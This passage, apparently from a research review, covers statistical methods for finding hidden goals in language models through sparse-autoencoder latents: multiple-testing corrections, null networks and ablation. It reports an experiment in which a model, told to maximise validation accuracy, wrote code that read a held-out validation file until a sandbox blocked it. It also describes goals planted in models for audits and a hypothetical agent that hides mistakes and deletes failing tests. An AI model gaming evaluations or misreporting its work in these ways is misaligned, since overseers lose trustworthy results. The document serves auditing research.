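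The sequences also let a researcher sample interventions adaptively, concentrating on those most likely to contradict an explanation. To keep the results valid, she has to draw a fixed share from the original distribution and weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling. It isn't clear that this helps. In a comparison on a small image classifier, plain random sampling took the least work at the median, both to show that a good explanation was accurate and to show that a poor one wasn't.

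A confidence sequence covers one quantity that the researcher names in advance. For a researcher who scans many components and reports the best, Asiaee suggests dividing the 5 per cent error rate among them or using e-values. With the simple construction, dividing it among a million latents widens the interval at 2,000 prompts from 0.070 to only 0.091.

### Choosing freely from a fixed list

Researchers often explore by reading a long list of results, grouping the interesting ones and following a hunch. In 2011, Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari described a method that suits this approach. The researcher picks any set of hypotheses after seeing all the results, and the method gives an upper limit on how many of them are false discoveries. With 95 per cent confidence, the limits are correct for every possible set at once, so it doesn't matter how she chose hers.

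The method, called closed testing, first tests every group of hypotheses at the 5 per cent level, against the null hypothesis that nothing in the group is real. It rules out a group only if the tests reject that group and every larger group that contains it. The limit for her chosen set is the size of the largest group within it that the method hasn't ruled out.

This works because of the test on one group, which contains all the true null hypotheses in the family. That test rejects the group at most 5 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the method can't rule out any smaller group inside it, including the true nulls in the researcher's set, so the limit is at least the number of those true nulls. A million latents form 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ groups, but the guarantee depends only on this one test being right.

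Nobody has to run all those tests. If she uses a test based on Simes's inequality, she can rely on a simple consequence. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, fewer than u idle latents have a p-value of

u × 0.05/m

or less, for u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, all at the same time. She can therefore count the latents in her set that pass any one of these cutoffs and subtract u − 1.

Suppose she reads through the results for a million latents and picks 40 that seem to be about secrecy. Nine have p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so they would pass a Bonferroni correction. Twenty-five have p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁷, the cutoff for u = 10, so at least 25 − (10 − 1) = 16 of the 40 are really associated with the odd behaviour. She can't tell which 16 these are, but she can drop some of the 40 or add others and calculate a new limit without further correction.

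The limits are conservative. In the earlier example with 200 real differences, Benjamini–Hochberg typically reports 107 real latents and 12 false ones. For that list, this method would typically guarantee that at least about 50 are real.

She has to fix the family of tests before she sees any results that depend on the labels. The family includes the latents, the prompts, the statistical test and the way she scores each latent. She can include three layers and two kinds of score if she counts all six million combinations. She can't add a latent from an SAE she trains later, a new combination of latents or a set of secrecy prompts she chose because of the results. Those need their own confirmation data.

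Simes's inequality also assumes independence or a suitable form of positive dependence, which two-sided tests of correlated latents may not satisfy. She can avoid this assumption by shuffling the labels and replacing 0.05 in the cutoffs with the largest value for which at least 95 per cent of the shuffles have, for every u, fewer than u latents with p-values below the u-th cutoff. If she uses Bonferroni for the group tests instead, the guarantee holds under any dependence, but it covers only the latents that Holm's method would report anyway.

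### Attempts that nobody recorded

All these methods fail if a researcher leaves some of the tests unrecorded. If the researcher tries 20 independent versions of a hypothesis on the confirmation data and records only the best result, a true null is about 20 times as likely to pass a strict cutoff as the procedure assumes.

In competitions, where the same problem arises, the Ladder mechanism limits what competitors can learn from a leaderboard by showing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the same competitor's previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that competitors can get around this by opening a new account for each submission, because a new account has no previous best to beat. The equivalent in a research team would be several people or AI agents testing ideas on the same prompts, each with a separate error budget.

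An automated search can also record every test but correct for too few of them. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta et al., 2026) describes ExperiGen, in which one AI agent proposes hypotheses about a dataset and another tests them. The first agent sees each p-value and effect size and refines its hypothesis up to T times. The system accepts a hypothesis if its p-value is below α/T.

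This cutoff accounts for the refinements of each starting idea but not for the number of starting ideas. If an agent tried 100 ideas at a 5 per cent level and the data contained no real effects, up to five could be expected to yield a false discovery even with valid p-values. The p-values may also be invalid, because each refinement responds to detailed results from the same data. Data scientists who reviewed ExperiGen's hypotheses judged fewer than 5 per cent to be false discoveries, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for earlier methods. These figures are encouraging, but they measure expert judgement rather than the tests' error rate.

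Sargsyan tries to make unrecorded tests impossible. The program that runs each test also updates the error budget, so an agent can't get a result without the test counting against the budget. A separate sandbox removes the validation file from the environment where the agent's code runs. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code under instructions that rewarded only validation accuracy and told it to load any validation data it could find. Every working program it wrote read the file when there was no sandbox, and none could when the sandbox was in place. Under ordinary instructions, the model never tried to read the file, although it knew where the file was. The sandbox isn't yet part of the running system, and it can't protect public data that an agent could get from elsewhere.

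If an agent cannot access the confirmation labels, only its requests to test something on the locked data need counting, and the program that holds the labels can count them. Nobody has to record the agent's experiments on other prompts. An agent with access to the network can still generate new prompts until one batch happens to support its idea, but that batch is selection data, and the idea still has to pass on the locked prompts.

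## Does a latent that survives correction reveal a goal?

A latent that survives correction doesn't reveal a goal by itself. A correction can show that the latent's association with the odd behaviour isn't due to chance in the sample, but many real associations have nothing to do with goals. The latent may respond to the length of the odd prompts, or to words that even an untrained network would tell apart. To rule out such explanations, the researcher has to compare her network with others and run experiments that change the latent's activation.

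### Real differences that don't matter

So far, the null hypothesis has been that a latent's mean activation is exactly the same on odd and normal prompts. This is false for almost every latent, because two sets of prompts nearly always differ a little in topic, length or punctuation. The resulting differences in activation are usually too small to detect with 2,000 prompts, but they become detectable with a larger sample.

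Suppose the true differences of the million latents are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, in units of each latent's own standard deviation. The table shows how many pass Bonferroni.

| Prompts | Smallest difference she can reliably detect | Latents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.28 SD | about 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 SD | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 SD | 590,000 |

None of these is a false discovery, since every difference is real. But if a latent's true difference is 0.02 and she picks one odd and one normal prompt at random, the latent activates more on the odd one only about 50.6 per cent of the time.

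She can instead test whether the difference is larger than a size that would matter to her, such as 0.2 standard deviations. A latent then passes only if its measured difference exceeds 0.2 by 5.33 standard errors, which puts the cutoff at 0.44 with 2,000 prompts and 0.23 with 100,000. Almost none of the million latents in this example would pass, however many prompts she collected.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from simulated physics, where a program looks for quantities missing from a conservation law. When nothing was missing, a rule based on significance alone raised false alarms over small calibration errors. Requiring the imbalance to exceed the scale of the measurement noise removed them, and the program still recovered a hidden charge of 1.200 per event as 1.192.

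A threshold on activation still measures only association. She would get closer to what she wants to know by ablating the latent and setting a threshold on how much the odd behaviour changes.

### What a computational null holds fixed

A computational null is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism the researcher is looking for. If her whole analysis gives equally good results on this system, her original results are not evidence of the mechanism. Shuffling the labels is similar, but it leaves the trained network unchanged.

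*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test that works like a permutation test but uses null networks instead of shuffles. Twenty null networks are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05. What she learns from a small p-value depends on what the null networks keep from the trained network. In the table, an embedding is the vector the network first uses to represent a token.

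| Null | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights | Architecture, prompts and labels | Everything the network learned |
| New random weights after the embeddings | The above, plus the learned embeddings | Everything the network learned to do with them |
| A new random vector each time a token occurs | The other trained weights | Any link between a word and its vector |
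| New random weights in one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | What that block learned |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Alignment with a fixed list of directions |
| A checkpoint from partway through training | Whatever the network had learned by then | Whatever it learned later |
| A partly random SAE | The trained language model and its activations | Part of what the SAE learned |

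Some of these nulls are useless for some claims. For example, rotating the activations can't test an ordinary linear probe trained from scratch, because training will recover the rotated direction and the probe will score the same.

A network with random weights is also an easy null to reject. A trained network has learned English and the random one hasn't, so a latent can pass this test without having anything to do with a goal. A better comparison would be a model with the same training except for the part that may have taught the hidden goal. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had close to this, because they could compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. A researcher who doesn't know where a goal came from may have no such model.

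### A hundred untrained BERTs

The activations of the untrained BERT mentioned earlier correlated weakly with film-review sentiment. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests whether a trained BERT does any better. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences, using cross-validation, and did the same with 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the network.

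Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. An untrained network still gives each word its own vector, so the average activation over a review depends on the review's words, and that alone is probably enough to do well.

The researchers also trained probes to predict parts of speech on 500 sentences. This time only the middle layers beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer.

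These results show that "better than chance" was the wrong standard for claiming that the network had learned to represent sentiment. The other layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings, and the trained network's advantage on sentiment grew in later layers, though it didn't reach significance.

Computational nulls need their own correction for multiple tests. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null networks to reach. The researcher can avoid needing the extra networks by recording the best layer's score in each null network, just as she would record the best latent's score in each shuffle.

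### Readable latents from random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a latent with a clear description is more likely to be something the model uses. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

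A larger language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. Each description's score measured how well the larger model, using only that description, could judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the latent fired. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, especially when the networks were larger. When every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

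Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A description such as "the word *secret*" can therefore be accurate for a latent in a network that has learned nothing. If the odd prompts contain that word more often, the latent can also survive a multiple-testing correction.

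Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they froze each latent's direction at its random starting value. In another, they froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent fires, at random values. In a third, they let the directions train but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

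| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because such an SAE can learn a good deal in training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some unrelated direction, far above the roughly 0.02 that is typical of two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

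The language model's activations contain the same information in every version, and these results suggest that many different sets of directions can give access to it. If a latent from one SAE predicts the odd behaviour, the association may be real, but the researcher can't conclude from it that the model uses that direction as a unit.

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. A goal that a model rarely acts on could therefore have no latent of its own. If so, neither a correction nor more prompts would help a search through the latents find it.

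A full random-network null takes a lot of computing time for an SAE search, because each random network needs its own SAE. Their SAEs each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training 99 would take about 50 days, whereas 999 label shuffles take minutes. The latents of two SAEs also don't match up, so the researcher can only compare something like the best score in each.

### Does ablation bear out the association?

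In October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reported how often an associated latent also has the expected effect. The researchers trained SAEs on four combinations of Pythia model and layer. They paired each latent with the next token most over-represented when the latent fired, and called the latent enriched if that token was more than four times as common as usual.

They first checked that fake latents would fall short of the threshold. For each of the four combinations, they tried a random direction, a latent with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a real latent and a latent that almost never fired. All 16 did fall short, but rejecting fake latents is not enough to show that the enriched latents are trustworthy.

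The researchers then ablated the most enriched latents on separate text and measured how much the model's predictions worsened, both for each latent's token and elsewhere. They counted a latent as supported if predictions of its token worsened clearly more than predictions elsewhere. They matched each latent with three controls from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different top token. Of 600 selected latents, 405 had enough data and a suitable control.

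Ablation supported 45 per cent of the enriched latents and 0.5 per cent of the controls. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore useful evidence that a latent affects its token, but ablation did not support such an effect for most enriched latents. The share of enriched latents supported varied from 24 to 58 per cent across the four combinations.

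Some of the failures may come from the test itself. To check its sensitivity, the researchers ablated directions derived from the model's gradient that should affect the prediction. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 per cent of these directions and supported 40 per cent of the enriched latents. In the larger model, ablating the gradient directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the check couldn't validate the test.

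When the researchers instead activated latents where they were normally inactive, 65 per cent had the expected effect, and 70 per cent passed at least one of the two tests. These latents only had to influence a single token. A goal is much more complicated to attribute to a latent, so the success rate for goals could well be lower.

### Why more prompts can't reveal the effect

Guo and colleagues, also in October 2026, proved that observing a model on natural prompts doesn't in general determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, an activation has two coordinates that are always equal on natural text. The output depends only on the second, so raising the first alone doesn't change it. But a probe that reads the first coordinate on natural text has a slope of 1, so a researcher might expect that raising that coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1.

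She could not have found the problem with any number of natural prompts, because the coordinates always vary together on those prompts. The general proof works the same way. We start with the function that turns activations into outputs and add a slope along some direction in which natural activations never vary. The new function gives the same output on every natural prompt, so every correlation, significance test and probe coefficient stays the same. But steering along that direction now has a different effect, which we can make as large as we like and either positive or negative.

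The theorem allows almost any smooth response function, so stronger assumptions about the network could narrow the possibilities. A researcher with access to the weights has an easier option, the gradient estimates mentioned earlier. The first-order effect of an intervention is

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where H is the activation on a prompt, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to it, F is the output, and ∇F is its gradient.

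The table shows how often each method predicted the correct sign when Guo and colleagues ablated single latents, counting only ablations that had some effect.

| Model | Gradient estimate | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

These figures make the probe look somewhat worse than it is. It uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no effect for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, roughly 30 to 37 per cent of the selected latents had a noticeable estimated effect but a probe prediction at or near zero.

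These latents had passed Benjamini–Hochberg within their task. In the median case, the first-order effect of steering along one was only about 3 to 5 per cent as large as its probe coefficient implied. The most significant latent also rarely had the largest steering effect. The gradient estimate identified the candidate with the largest effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, the discovery statistic in three and the probe coefficient in one.

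The gradient is also limited because it describes small changes. Its predictions were very inaccurate for most latents when steering at five times a latent's highest observed activation. In Gemma-2-2B, sets of latents chosen by the discovery statistic had larger average ablation effects than sets chosen by gradient. Even a perfect prediction of one intervention's effect doesn't show that the latent is the main cause of a behaviour.

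### The search for a reasoning latent

A latent can also have a large, replicable association with a behaviour because it responds to words that accompany the behaviour. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined this for step-by-step reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared latents' activations on reasoning texts and ordinary web text, and kept the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference.

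In the main experiments, the top 100 differences averaged between 0.68 and 1.04 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts in each group, even the lower figure corresponds to a z-score of about 15, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Ma and colleagues would call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it met three criteria:

- It is much more active on reasoning than on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
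- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style.

To test the second criterion, they inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates. They classified each latent by its strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens, so a latent could easily fall into the weakest category by chance. But 23 to 66 per cent of the candidates in the main experiments met even their strictest definition, a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

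For 248 of the remaining latents, Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what the latent detected, then ordinary texts that should trigger it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 met the criteria, and 236 were, with high confidence, responding to something else. Common triggers included openers such as "Let's break down" and formal phrases such as "We are given".

A latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly would probably fail this test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop after three of each kind. Running the same procedure on latents whose meaning is well established would show how many good ones it rejects. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model may represent reasoning across many latents.

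They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour telltale words. Suppose a behaviour always comes with one fixed cue, while the rest of its activation, of average size b, varies over k − 1 other directions. An SAE that penalises activity with strength λ then recovers at most this share of the varying part's energy:

√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If λ is half of b, this is at most 29 per cent for 25 directions and 1.4 per cent for 100. The cue is easier to keep because it is concentrated in one direction. The model is heavily simplified, but the problem it describes is plausible in a search for goals. For example, if an agent hides its mistakes in a hundred different ways and often writes "all tests pass" when it does so, the researcher may find a latent for the phrase.

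### Goals planted on purpose

One way to test whether a search can detect a goal is to plant one in a model. Wu and Che (2026) did this with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They used small sets of added weights to give each model three objectives, one at a time: to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and to slip in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

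Their method first trains a shared dictionary of features on four other models and uses it to reconstruct the target's activations. It then trains a small SAE of 4,096 latents on what the dictionary couldn't reconstruct. This mostly removes features that the target shares with the other models, so fewer features compete with a new objective.

Wu and Che ranked the remaining latents by how much more active they were on answers that expressed the objective than on matched control answers. A latent for the planted objective came first in all six paired runs. On Mistral, the best such latent ranked twelfth on average with an ordinary SAE and ninth with a dictionary trained on the target and one other model. They didn't train these two alternatives on Qwen.

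Six successes out of six are encouraging but don't establish a high success rate. If the runs were independent, a method that worked only 61 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all six.

They then suppressed the top six latents while the models wrote. At full strength, suppression cut the share of answers expressing the objective from 100 per cent to zero, while the controls stayed at zero. The controls are weaker evidence than they look, because their rate started at zero and couldn't fall. An intervention that made every answer vague would give the same figures, and Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic. Checking whether the control answers were still good would be more informative.

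A planted goal is a positive control. If a search can't find one, it isn't reassuring when the same search finds nothing in another model. But success on planted goals is weaker evidence that the search would find goals a model learned by itself.

Wu and Che already had prompts that brought out each objective, whereas an auditor may not know what triggers a hidden one. The objectives came with distinctive words, so finding a latent for "Lunaria Mousse" was enough to succeed. Wu and Che also knew the answer, so they could recognise it in the list. The objectives were absent from the other four models by design. If ordinary training had given all five models the same goal, it would have looked normal in the shared dictionary.

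Testing on models with planted goals doesn't measure false discoveries either, because every contrast between two sets of answers has a top-ranked latent, whether or not the model has a planted goal. To measure false discoveries, the researcher also needs models that were trained on something harmless and have equally large added weights, and an auditor who doesn't know which models have a planted goal.

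Wu and Che also searched Qwen with nothing planted and found a cluster of latents for emergency powers, media suspension and similar topics. Suppressing the cluster reduced the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 per cent, and had essentially no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. The effect is real, but there is no known answer to compare it with. They describe the finding as a difference between Qwen and the four reference models, and note that it might disappear with a different set of reference models.

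### Searching only for leads

Many researchers would reply that a first search doesn't need a correction, because it only picks out latents worth testing and the causal test will rule out the false positives. Wang and colleagues worked this way when they checked their top-ranked latents by steering.

Even some critics of current practice support the defence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements, and Guo and colleagues consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates. In the earlier example of 200 real differences among a million latents, the top 1,000 would contain about 174 of them, while only 33 would pass Bonferroni. If a false lead takes only a little computing time to check, a strict correction at this stage saves little and discards most of the real differences.

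This is convincing for the search itself, but it means that all the proof must come from the later tests. Those tests need new prompts and a correction that covers every lead, steering strength and measure of behaviour the researcher tries. About 826 of the 1,000 leads would be idle, and testing each at the 5 per cent level without a correction would produce about 41 false confirmations.

Testing on new prompts and applying a correction don't rule out interventions that work for the wrong reason. Suppose that steering strongly with almost any latent disturbs the model, and that 2 per cent of latents make it misbehave as a result. About 17 of the idle leads would then have a real effect, which would replicate on new prompts. To estimate how many of her successes arise this way, she can steer with 1,000 control latents that fire about as often and as strongly as her leads. If 60 of her leads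 change the behaviour and 20 of the controls do, she could expect about a third of her successes even from latents chosen without regard to the behaviour.

The tests also have to match the claim. Steering can show that a latent is able to produce the odd behaviour, but testing whether the model normally relies on it requires ablation. Neither method shows that the latent represents a goal rather than a topic or a style, so the researcher also needs situations where the suspected goal is present without its usual vocabulary, or the vocabulary without the goal. For example, a latent for hiding mistakes should be active when the agent quietly deletes a failing test, but inactive when it summarises a news story about a cover-up. Ablating the latent should make the agent more likely to report the failing test.

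She should also be careful about discarding leads that fail an ablation test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that ablation can leave behaviour unchanged because other parts of the network compensate. Unless the same test has detected latents or directions with a known effect, finding no change in behaviour isn't good evidence that the latent plays no part.
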